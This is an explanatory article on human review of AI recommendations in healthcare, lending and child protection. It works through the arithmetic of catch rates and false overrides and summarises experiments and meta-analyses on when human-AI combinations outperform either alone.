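# Human oversight of AI recommendations in healthcare, finance and public policy: what changes between domains

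## What a human reviewer does in a hospital, a bank and a public agency

In human oversight of AI recommendations, software scores a case or proposes a decision, and a person decides what to do. A radiologist reads a brain scan on which a program has already marked a possible bleed. A loan officer opens an application with "decline" at the top of the screen. A child-protection worker takes a report about a family and sees a risk number between 1 and 20. All three can disagree with the software, and their employers count on them to do so when it is wrong. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

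The *reviewer* is the person who sees an AI recommendation about a case and makes the final decision. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from researchers in computer science, psychology and law, separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from the slower work of engineers who watch for declining performance and compliance officers who enforce the rules. The reviewer does real-time oversight, one case at a time.

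### A head scan

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and the doctors order a CT scan of the head. Gaube and colleagues use a scan of this kind as a hypothetical example. The AI tool highlights suspect regions on the images and gives a probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding). The radiologist or emergency physician sees the scan along with the highlights and the score, and can usually read the patient's record or phone the colleague who ordered the scan.

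The physician has wide freedom to dismiss a highlighted region, add a bleed that the tool missed, or rewrite the report that the tool generated. The patient may soon go to surgery if the physician confirms a bleed, or go home if the scan is clear. Worsening symptoms or a repeat scan will often reveal a wrong reading within hours or days, though the person who made it may never find out. A senior radiologist may audit readings later, and a hospital that notices a pattern of errors can restrict the tool to certain patients or suspend it.

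### A loan application

Suppose the owner of a bakery applies for a loan to open a second shop. Practice differs between banks, but in a common arrangement, software receives the application form, the owner's credit history, the firm's accounts and perhaps its bank transactions. It returns an estimated chance of default and a recommendation to approve the loan, decline it or refer the application to a human. The loan officer sees this output next to the documents. The officer may also have visited the bakery, and may know that roadworks outside the door caused last year's bad quarter.

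Bank policy usually constrains a loan officer more than hospital rules constrain a physician. Overriding a recommendation may require a written reason, and a large loan may require a second signature. But the officer can also choose an option between approval and refusal, such as a smaller loan, a higher rate or a demand for collateral. The bank finds out over months or years whether an approved borrower repays, but it never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

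### A call about a child

The caseworker's routine is the best documented of the three, because several American counties have let researchers study it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped build the tool, describe the steps in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. When someone such as a teacher reports a concern about a child, an investigation follows automatically if the allegation meets the state's definition of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator.

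The screener reads the allegation, checks the family's history in county records, and then runs the tool. The model uses past reports to child protection, court and jail records, other county data and the child's birth record, but not race. It predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Allegheny County's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood that the child will experience harm. Removal is an action by the authorities, and a child can be harmed without being removed.

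For most reports, the screener sees only one number, the highest score of any child in the household, and no recommendation. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a "High Risk Protocol" notice replaces the number. Investigation becomes the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to screen the report out. If the score is low and no child in the household is under 12, a similar notice recommends against investigating, but the screener can disregard it without approval.

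Staff often override the high-risk default. According to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they followed it in 61 percent of such reports between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode it in the rest, about two in five. For a score of 14 without the default, the tool makes no recommendation, so it is hard to say what would count as an override.

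If the county screens the report in, an investigator who never sees the score visits the family and must finish within 60 days. The county may then close the matter, offer or impose services, keep monitoring the family or, in severe cases, ask a court to remove the child.

A large county in Colorado arranges the same decision differently. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes teams of about five social workers who meet each weekday morning, hear the allegation read aloud, consult the score if they wish, and talk until they agree. They have minutes per family, and no score triggers a default decision. The Colorado model also uses no information about the current allegation, which the team is expected to assess itself. The model works mainly from the household's past contact with child protection. A child with no history may therefore score low on a clear allegation of sexual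 abuse, which state law obliges the team to investigate, while a child with a long history may score high on a call that alleges nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect.

### Accepting too much, rejecting too much

A reviewer can err by accepting wrong recommendations (*overreliance*) or rejecting right ones (*underreliance*). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats both as failures to tell good advice from bad. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation from a fairly accurate system will score well without making that distinction.

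The terms overreliance and underreliance describe behaviour without specifying its cause. Overreliance may come from *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and check it too little. Underreliance may come from *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice, especially after seeing it err. Other causes are also possible. For example, a radiologist may accept a false "no bleed" because the bleed is too faint for anyone to see, and a loan officer may accept a bad recommendation because the override form takes an afternoon to complete.

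The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) illustrates two reasons reviewers may defer to AI. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong. The briefing treats this as automation bias. It also describes operators who hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. This is closer to self-protection, and training people to be more sceptical would probably do little about it.

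Underreliance is harder to recognise from outside. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match. They said the algorithm put too much weight on history and did not account for context. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool, although the behaviour looks like aversion, and the workers' objections may have been valid. Calling this underreliance would require knowing that the scores were right in the cases where the workers disagreed, which the transcripts cannot show.

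### Aversion and appreciation

Research on these tendencies began with two well-known findings that seemed to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well MBA students had done, and chose whether to stake a bonus on a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model perform, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even though 83 percent of the people who watched both had seen the model beat the human.

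Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm. They asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds), and let them revise their guesses. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 percent for people who believed it came from other participants.

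The findings conflict less than the titles suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, people in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts beforehand chose the model more often than the human. Seeing the model err made people less likely to choose it. Researchers call such a factor a *moderator* because it changes the size or direction of an effect. Expertise is also a moderator. When Logg and colleagues tested national security professionals who make forecasts regularly, the professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

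People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so it may depend on the alternative being someone else's estimate. That makes the result harder to apply to hospitals or banks, where reviewers nearly always weigh the AI's view against their own.

These experiments also differ from real review in other ways. In the MBA studies, people made one choice that bound them for ten forecasts, while a physician can accept the tool's reading of one scan and reject the next. In a follow-up closer to the reviewer's situation, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. The participants were also unlike professional reviewers. The 2015 studies used university laboratory volunteers and online workers with a few dollars at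 stake, and later research has continued to rely on novices, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### Where the three jobs differ

The child-protection column below draws on the counties in Pennsylvania and Colorado. The other two columns describe ordinary practice in broad terms, because caseloads in particular vary too much between employers for one figure to be useful.

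| | Head scan | Small-business loan | Report about a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Radiologist or emergency physician | Loan officer, often with a second signature for large loans | Screener and supervisor in Allegheny; a team of about five in Colorado |
| How fast the truth appears | Often hours or days | Months or years | Months or years, if at all |
| Which outcomes stay unseen | Small bleeds that heal unnoticed after discharge | Whether declined applicants would have repaid | Much of the harm in families that nobody visits |
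| Which error costs more, and to whom | A missed bleed, to the patient | A default, to the bank; a wrongful refusal, to the applicant | Missed abuse, to the child; a needless investigation, to the whole family |
| How many cases | Many in a shift | Few, each taking hours or days | Minutes per report in Colorado; at least 680 reports a month for all of Allegheny's screeners together, from the counts in Rittenhouse and colleagues |
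| Is accuracy the only aim? | Nearly, though speed matters | No: also profit, bank policy and fair-lending law | No: also legal thresholds, fairness, and whether a visit would help |

The trade-off between missing real cases and acting on false ones is sharpest in child protection. Grimon and Mills calculate from California records for 2014 to 2019 that most children whom authorities confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that was not investigated. This is a reason to investigate more reports, but roughly 37 percent of American children already go through an investigation before adulthood, and agencies cannot visit every family.

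The last row causes more trouble than it may seem to. A scan can settle whether a patient's head is bleeding, and a recommendation that gets this wrong is wrong, but a child's risk score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to action. Grimon and Mills distinguish the level of risk, which the model predicts, from the benefit of another investigation, which workers seem to have considered as well. A family may be at high risk and already have all the help the agency can give, so a worker who leaves that family alone may be making the right decision even though the prediction was correct.

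### Differences inside each domain

None of the columns represents its whole domain. In medicine, a second scan can show whether a radiologist missed a bleed, but a psychiatric diagnosis rests largely on conversation and observation, and laboratory tests can rarely settle it. In finance, an analyst who checks card payments for fraud handles many small cases, and the cardholder can often say within a day whether a payment was genuine. The small-business lender handles few cases and waits years to learn whether a decision was right.

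Agencies screen calls about children differently, as Allegheny's defaults and Colorado's team meetings show, and scores are also used at other points in the process. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a tool in Northampton County over 14 months and 4,752 referrals. Supervisors there received the score alongside the standard case records, and access to it affected foster-care placements and services, which are more serious decisions than whether to send someone to the home.

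A card-fraud analyst has more in common with a radiologist than with a business lender in the same bank, both in the pace of the work and in how soon the answer comes. The domain of a study, such as healthcare or finance, is therefore a poor guide to whether its result will hold elsewhere. Judging that requires knowing which of these differences change how well review works.

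## How to measure what a reviewer adds, and whether the domain changes it

Review changes a decision only when the reviewer overrides the AI. Some overrides correct an AI error and others introduce a new one, so what a reviewer adds depends on the balance between them. Two rates are enough to work out that balance. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the *false override rate* is the share of correct recommendations overridden.

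### A decision with two options

Take a decision with only two possible answers, such as "bleed" or "no bleed". Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the reviewer's catch rate and f the false override rate. The final answer is right if the AI was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in p(1 − f) of all cases. It is also right if the AI was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens in (1 − p)c of cases. So:

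joint accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Without a reviewer, accuracy would be p. Review therefore helps only if the rescued cases, (1 − p)c, outnumber the spoiled ones, pf. Rearranging gives the condition:

c/f > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time makes four correct recommendations for each wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one.

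Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 percent of an AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct recommendations. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 80 of them and overrides 40 of the 800 correct recommendations, so accuracy rises to 84 percent. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, it makes only 50 errors. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 20 of them but overrides 47 or 48 of the 950 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls to 92.25 percent. This reviewer improves accuracy only when the AI is right less than eight ninths of the time, or about 89 percent.

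Many decisions have more than two options. A loan officer who overrides a wrong "approve" may offer a smaller loan when the right answer was to refuse. For such decisions, c should count only overrides that end in the right answer.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

A missed bleed can kill a patient, while a needless second look at a clear scan costs some time and money. Accuracy counts each as one error. To separate them, let an accepted error do k times as much harm as a wrong override, and measure harm in units of one wrong override. Without review, the average harm per case is (1 − p)k. With review, the errors that slip through do (1 − p)(1 − c)k of harm and the wrong overrides add pf. Review then reduces harm if:

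c/f > p/((1 − p)k)

With k = 10 and an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio needed drops from 19 to 1.9, and the reviewer in the example is well above that. In 1,000 cases, the AI alone would do 500 units of harm. With review, the 30 errors the reviewer misses do 300 units and the wrong overrides add 47.5, so harm falls by about 30 percent even though accuracy goes down. The table shows the same reviewer (c = 0.40, f = 0.05) at four levels of AI accuracy.

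| AI accuracy | c/f needed to raise accuracy | Accuracy after review | c/f needed to reduce harm (k = 10) | Harm per 1,000 cases, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 84% | 0.4 | 2,000 and 1,240 |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% | 0.9 | 1,000 and 645 |
| 95% | 19 | 92.25% | 1.9 | 500 and 347.5 |
| 99% | 99 | 94.45% | 9.9 | 100 and 109.5 |

Where the ratio needed is below one, even random overrides would reduce harm. This suggests that the AI returns "no bleed" far too readily, and the hospital would do better to change the software's cut-off than to rely on a reviewer to compensate.

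Using one value of k for every recommendation assumes that accepting an AI error is always more harmful than wrongly overriding the AI. That is true of scans the AI calls clear. On scans it flags, the wrong override is more harmful, because it means missing a real bleed, while accepting a false alarm may mean only a repeat scan. If k is one tenth for flagged scans and 80 percent of the flags are correct, c/f has to exceed 40. A reviewer whose c/f is eight could then reduce harm on scans called clear and increase it on flagged ones. To find out whether review is working, a hospital should calculate p, c and f separately for each kind of recommendation.

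Choosing k requires a judgement about what matters. A bank can estimate it fairly closely by comparing the loss on a default with the profit on a good loan. Child protection has no agreed way to weigh a missed case of abuse against a needless investigation, and people who weigh them differently will disagree about whether the same reviewer helps. *Triage Score* (2026), an analysis of a randomised trial of judges' pretrial release decisions in Utah, makes this choice explicit. It compares judges alone, judges with a risk tool and the tool alone on expected utility, which weights outcomes by how good or bad they are.

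### What happens as models improve

The more accurate the model, the harder it is for the same reviewer to improve on it. A reviewer who caught every error but overrode 5 percent of correct recommendations would stop raising accuracy once the AI was right more than about 95 percent of the time. If the AI was right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who caught 40 percent of its errors would raise accuracy only if they overrode fewer than about four in every thousand correct recommendations.

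Reviewers' performance changes as the model improves. Improving a model probably removes its obvious errors first and leaves the ones that people also find hard to spot, which would lower the catch rate. Reviewers who rarely see an error may also override less often, which would lower both rates.

One response is to review fewer cases, though someone has to know which ones to review. Suppose 40 of the 95-percent-accurate AI's 50 errors fall in a recognisable group of 200 difficult cases. If the reviewer sees only that group, the same two rates produce 16 rescued cases and 8 spoiled ones, and accuracy rises to 95.8 percent, whereas it fell to 92.25 percent when the same reviewer looked at every case.

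*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 online participants and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions and the majority of human answers on 49.9 percent. Humans were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78 percent. Passing questions to the humans when the model was unsure scored 69.3 percent, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions to pass to humans.

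Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, marginally above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. The participants were members of the public, and some answered graduate-level science questions. A radiologist looking at a scan has much more to contribute. But the model, GPT-5-mini, is also well behind the strongest current models, whose accuracy leaves less room for anyone to improve on.

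The accuracy argument for having a person check every recommendation therefore weakens as models improve. The table shows that the harm from rare disasters can still justify checking, but at 99 percent accuracy even a tenfold difference in harm is not enough to justify using this reviewer.

### What an override rate leaves out

Organisations usually know how often their staff override the AI, because software records it. That figure combines catches, where staff correct a wrong recommendation, with false overrides, where they reject a right one. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff in Catalonia's prisons agree 96.8 percent of the time with RisCanvi, a tool that rates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, so they override 32 ratings in every thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of the ratings are right. If all 32 overrides are catches,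 staff catch 32 percent of the errors and raise accuracy to 93.2 percent. If all 32 are false overrides, they catch none and accuracy drops to 86.8 percent. Allegheny's call screeners look far more independent, because they overrode two in five of the high-risk defaults, but their override rate doesn't show how many of those overrides were right either.

To separate the two rates, researchers need to know the right answer both for the recommendations the reviewer accepted and for those the reviewer overrode, and often they don't. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, on judges deciding whether to require cash bail before releasing an arrested person. If the judge requires bail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court or committed a new crime if released without it. Statisticians call this the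 selective labels problem. The trial also had no group of cases in which the algorithm decided alone, so comparing the judges' decisions with the algorithm's needs further assumptions.

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using cases with known answers, so they can measure how often people override the AI separately from how well they choose what to override. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does this by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It divides their shortfall into a part from following the AI too much or too little and a part from failing to tell good advice from bad.

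Overrides of wrong recommendations need to be counted separately from overrides of correct ones, because the override rate alone doesn't show how much a reviewer improves accuracy. The earlier reviewer overrode 120 of 1,000 recommendations from the 80-percent-accurate AI and raised accuracy to 84 percent. Someone who overrode 120 at random would catch about 24 errors and spoil 96 correct answers, lowering accuracy to 72.8 percent. Reviewers can also reach the same accuracy with very different override rates. One who catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 10 percent of correct answers also reaches 84 percent, but overrides 200 cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a similar pattern in preliminary results. Adding predicted outcomes to the AI's recommendations increased overreliance and made people less able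 to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, yet accuracy was similar across the groups.

### What 106 experiments found

The reviewer's result also needs a baseline. Researchers call it *augmentation* when the human and AI together do better than the human alone, and *synergy* when they do better than either alone. If the radiologist in the example would be right 85 percent of the time without help, and the pair reach 92.25 percent with the 95-percent-accurate AI, that is augmentation without synergy. A hospital that must by law keep a human in charge may care mostly about augmentation, but anyone deciding whether the human should be there at all needs to know whether there is synergy.

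In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that reported the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together, so that the combination could be compared with each on its own. From 5,126 search results they kept 74 papers, which contained 106 experiments and 370 separate results. The tasks included classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases (MIT Sloan, *Humans and AI*, 2024).

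The experiments measured performance on different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the combination's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. A small correction removes the upward bias that this calculation has in small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

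On average, people did better with AI than they would have done alone (augmentation, g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a synergy of g = 0.46. When the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI, with a synergy of g = −0.54. People in those experiments still did better with the AI's help than without it, and they gained more than people in the other experiments.

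Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an earlier series of experiments that used the same interface and pool of participants for different tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in each. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people with the AI scored 69. On identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 percent and people with the AI scored 90. Because the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, people could improve on it in either one only by correcting its errors at more than about 2.7 times the rate at which they overrode its right answers. They did this with the birds but not with the hotel reviews. To get from 73 to 90 percent on the birds, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, and more if they overrode any right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good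 at judging when to trust themselves. That fits these numbers, though the meta-analysis did not test it.

Results also differed by type of task. Decisions among fixed options, which are a reviewer's usual work, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Open-ended tasks such as writing showed a possible gain (g = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and could have been due to chance. In almost all the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the job between the human and the AI in advance.

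On average, it made no significant difference whether the AI gave an explanation, whether it showed a confidence level, or what type of participants took part. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence signals. That may go too far, because a meta-analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways, and an explanation that helps in some and hurts in others could average out to no effect. About 98 percent of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error, and the researchers expect that some factors matter only in combination, which they had too few studies to detect.

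The augmentation figure is probably too high. Tests for publication bias suggested that experiments were more likely to be published if AI helped people, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not adjust for this. They found no sign of this bias in the synergy results.

The larger limitation is the age of the experiments, which all came out between January 2020 and June 2023. Synergy varied with the year of publication even within that period. The overall figure of −0.23 reflects the tasks that researchers chose and the AI available then, so it isn't a reliable predictor of how a doctor will do with a current system. The split by relative ability is likely to last longer, because there is an arithmetical reason for it. If it does, better models will move more tasks from the group with gains into the group with losses.

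### Correcting the wrong cases

Averages across experiments do not show which recommendations people change. To study this directly, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school pupils had ranked in a national mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject, along with a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged. Others could adjust it, and did so 63 percent of the time.

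The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 points when participants could not change the recommendations and 18.0 when they could. This difference would matter little if the adjustments had removed the worst errors. But participants adjusted the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 points off, less often than the better ones (60 percent against 64) and by less when they did (9.6 points against 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed as an "emergency brake".

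This is plausibly because participants saw the same nine facts that the model used. If a pupil's profile looks weak but the pupil did very well in the test, the model and a person reading the profile will both predict too low a score. The model's largest errors therefore look the most reasonable. A reviewer is better placed to catch them if they have private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks, or have learned from past cases. These participants got no feedback during the experiment, and probably few knew much about American schools.

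People still liked being able to intervene. Two thirds chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human when they had to accept its prediction. When they could adjust the prediction, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in the predictions they submitted. If an employer asks staff whether review is working, they could easily say yes even when it makes decisions worse.

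### Testing for a domain effect

Vaccaro and colleagues did not examine domain as a moderator. They coded the type of data, the type of task and nine other features, none of which separates healthcare from finance or government. They also did not code whether participants learned the right answer afterwards, but a later re-analysis of the same experiments examined this.

Saying that domain matters usually means that something works differently in one domain than in another. If explanations raised the catch rate by 10 percentage points among radiologists and by 2 points among loan officers, the difference between these two effects, 8 points, would be the effect of domain on explanations. Statisticians call this an *interaction*. It is separate from any general gap between the groups. Radiologists might catch more errors than loan officers with or without explanations, even if explanations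 helped both groups equally.

Studies need many cases to detect an interaction, such as explanations helping reviewers more in one domain than in another. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting that explanations raise the catch rate from 40 to 50 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They need about 770 wrong recommendations, half with explanations and half without. To detect a 10-point difference between domains in the size of that rise, they need about 3,100, because the estimate combines the random error of four groups, each with a smaller share of the cases. For a 5-point difference, they need more than 12,000. Only wrong recommendations count towards a catch rate, so a study with a realistic, fairly accurate AI would need many times more cases in total. Experimenters usually make the AI err more often than it would in practice, which saves money but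 may change how people treat it.

Analysing each domain separately is easier, but a statistically significant effect in one and not the other is very weak evidence that the effect differs between them. Two nearly identical effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold, and a small study can miss an effect that a large one finds.

Even a properly measured interaction doesn't show what caused it. A radiologist and a loan officer differ in many ways, and "domain" covers all of them. Researchers can hold some of these differences constant. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once, asked people to predict income, reoffending and the outcome of dating. The researchers chose tasks on which people alone would be right 60 to 70 percent of the time, and kept the number of facts per case similar. This rules out difficulty as an explanation for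 differences between the tasks. But the tasks still differed in seriousness, because the researchers reminded participants that predicting reoffending matters in the real world.

Jobs also vary within each domain, so a difference between skin cancer diagnosis and mortgage lending may reflect those two jobs as much as the fields they belong to.

### The direct comparisons

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few direct tests of whether domain matters, by including it as a factor in their analysis. They showed 166 people a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg and asked them to imagine being the patient. Depending on the group, the technician checked the work against a reference book, asked an AI to check it, or worked while an AI monitored everything automatically. In half the groups, the technician made two errors and corrected them. The researchers combined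 these participants' ratings with those of 157 people from their earlier experiment on academic advising.

The participants in both experiments were lay observers who rated an expert working with AI. The participants did not review any recommendations themselves. The AI in the medical scenario was always right, so a reviewer would have had no errors to catch.

Kim and colleagues found that errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, with no significant difference between domains in the size of the drop. The effect of how AI entered the work differed by domain on one rating, perceived expertise. In medicine, automatic monitoring raised that rating by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the reference book. In advising, monitoring lowered it by 0.14 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between these two effects, about 1.25 points, remained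 statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Each combination of domain, type of AI and performance had only 22 to 29 people, so the study could easily have missed moderate interactions. Kim and colleagues say that their null results do not show that the domains are equivalent. Participants watched a short video in the medical experiment but used an interactive interface in the advising experiment, so the difference in perceived expertise could come from the format.

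Other researchers have compared what makes people trust an AI in different domains. Ploug and colleagues surveyed three representative samples of about 300 Danish adults, one each for finance, law and healthcare. Respondents repeatedly chose the one they would trust most from three AI systems that differed in six features. The researchers had used focus groups to help pick three decisions of about equal importance: a home loan, guilt in an assault case and a diagnosis of skin cancer. In finance and law, respondents gave the most weight to a professional taking responsibility for the final decision, while in healthcare they gave the most weight to the system's precision.

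An earlier survey of the same type gives reason for caution about attributing this apparent difference to the domain. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, which covered only healthcare, responsibility accounted for 46.8 percent of the weight in people's choices and the system's performance for only 6.6 percent. This is partly because every system in that survey performed at least as well as a physician, so respondents could ignore performance without risking worse care than a physician's. Surveys of this kind measure how much a feature matters over the range offered, and a different range can reverse the ranking of features within a single domain.

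Grankvist, Larsson and Lindström Kupiainen (2026) compared AI in supporting and autonomous roles across healthcare, finance, education and the workplace. Kim and colleagues summarise the results as showing that some broad preferences recurred in every domain, while views of the AI's role depended on the setting. *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction* describes experiments with 1,276 people across five areas of use, in which the AI and a human expert had equal ability. About half the participants trusted the two equally, but how closely trust matched ability varied considerably between areas. Holding ability constant makes this a fairer comparison than most, since people may otherwise trust AI less in medicine only because they believe it is less accurate there.

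### Trust ratings and overrides

All these comparisons concern what people think of an AI or of someone who uses it, which may not match whether they override the AI. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that always argued for its assigned ranking, and then ranked them again. The AI drew on the same evidence for everyone, but for half the participants it related its arguments to their personal situation.

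Among people who got the personal version, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others, and they moved further towards the AI's recommendation. Their trust in the AI's performance was almost the same, at 5.41 against 5.25 on a scale from 0 to 7. They reported feeling more influenced, but rated the quality and rightness of the advice no higher. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the effect of personalisation. The experiment had no right answer to check against, so it cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

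Raees and Papangelis similarly argue, from their review of experiments on reliance, that trust ratings do not reveal whether people accept AI advice in the right cases. Someone who distrusts a system can still follow it because there is no time to do anything else, and someone who trusts it can catch an occasional error. The survey results from Denmark may therefore be a good guide to what the public will accept from a bank or a hospital, but they do not show whether loan officers override AI advice more than doctors do, let alone whether they override it in the right cases.

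None of the cross-domain comparisons by Kim, Ploug or Grankvist and their colleagues measured a catch rate or a false override rate. A study that did would need working reviewers from each domain, several tasks per domain, cases with known answers and thousands of wrong recommendations. It is much easier to vary one component at a time, such as what the reviewer knows or how soon the correct answer becomes known, and ask which domains share that component.

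## What the reviewer knows that the AI does not

Suppose a bank's software recommends declining a bakery's loan application because sales fell last spring. The loan officer knows that roadworks closed the street that spring and have since finished. The software has no record of the roadworks, so the officer's knowledge of them is private information. Lenders call private information that nobody has turned into data *soft information*.

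In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people who saw the same nine facts as the model made its predictions slightly worse. To improve on a good model, a reviewer usually needs to have a fact the model lacks or notice an error in its inputs. The reviewer then has to weigh that information against the recommendation, which many professionals do badly.

### How strong a private fact has to be

If 90 percent of the software's "decline" recommendations are right, the odds are nine to one that this one is right. A temporary cause such as roadworks should change the officer's mind only if such causes are more than nine times as common among wrong "decline" recommendations as among right ones.

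Suppose the officer would find a temporary cause behind 30 percent of wrong refusals and 2 percent of right ones. Because such a cause is 15 times as common among wrong refusals, finding one raises the odds in favour of lending from 1:9 to 15:9. If the figure for right refusals were 6 percent, the cause would be only five times as common among wrong ones, and the odds would rise only to 5:9. The officer should then still decline, despite knowing something true and relevant that the software lacks.

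This applies the earlier condition for review to raise accuracy, c/f > p/(1 − p), to a single fact. An officer who overrides exactly when there is a temporary cause has a catch rate (c) of 30 percent and a false override rate (f) of 2 or 6 percent.

A fact that only the reviewer knows is often weaker evidence than it feels. Roadworks may explain a bakery's bad quarter, but owners of failing businesses also have explanations for bad quarters. The software may also already have the relevant information in another form. If it processes the bakery's bank transactions, it can detect the recovery in sales without any record of the roadworks.

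### Loan officers in Zhejiang

Some of the most detailed evidence on soft information comes from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, eastern China. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses 18,490 loans that the lender's officers approved in 2024.

Human officers made the company's lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then a regulatory cap on interest rates stopped the company from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. The AI began to reject so many applicants that the company could not grow as it wanted, so it hired new officers to make the final decision. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer and the employee who handled the application then meet the applicant online for about half an hour, and the officer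 decides.

The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of the loans that officers approved. The company had brought in officers partly to approve more loans, so these overrides suggest less distrust of the software than they might elsewhere. Officers also lent more than the AI recommended (162,000 yuan on average, against 127,000), for longer and at lower interest rates.

Chen and colleagues estimated what the officers added by comparing the actual profit on each loan with the profit it might have made on the AI's terms. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan and repaid it, which earned the company 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that under the AI's limit the borrower would have drawn half as much, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference,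 or 2.44 percent of the amount lent.

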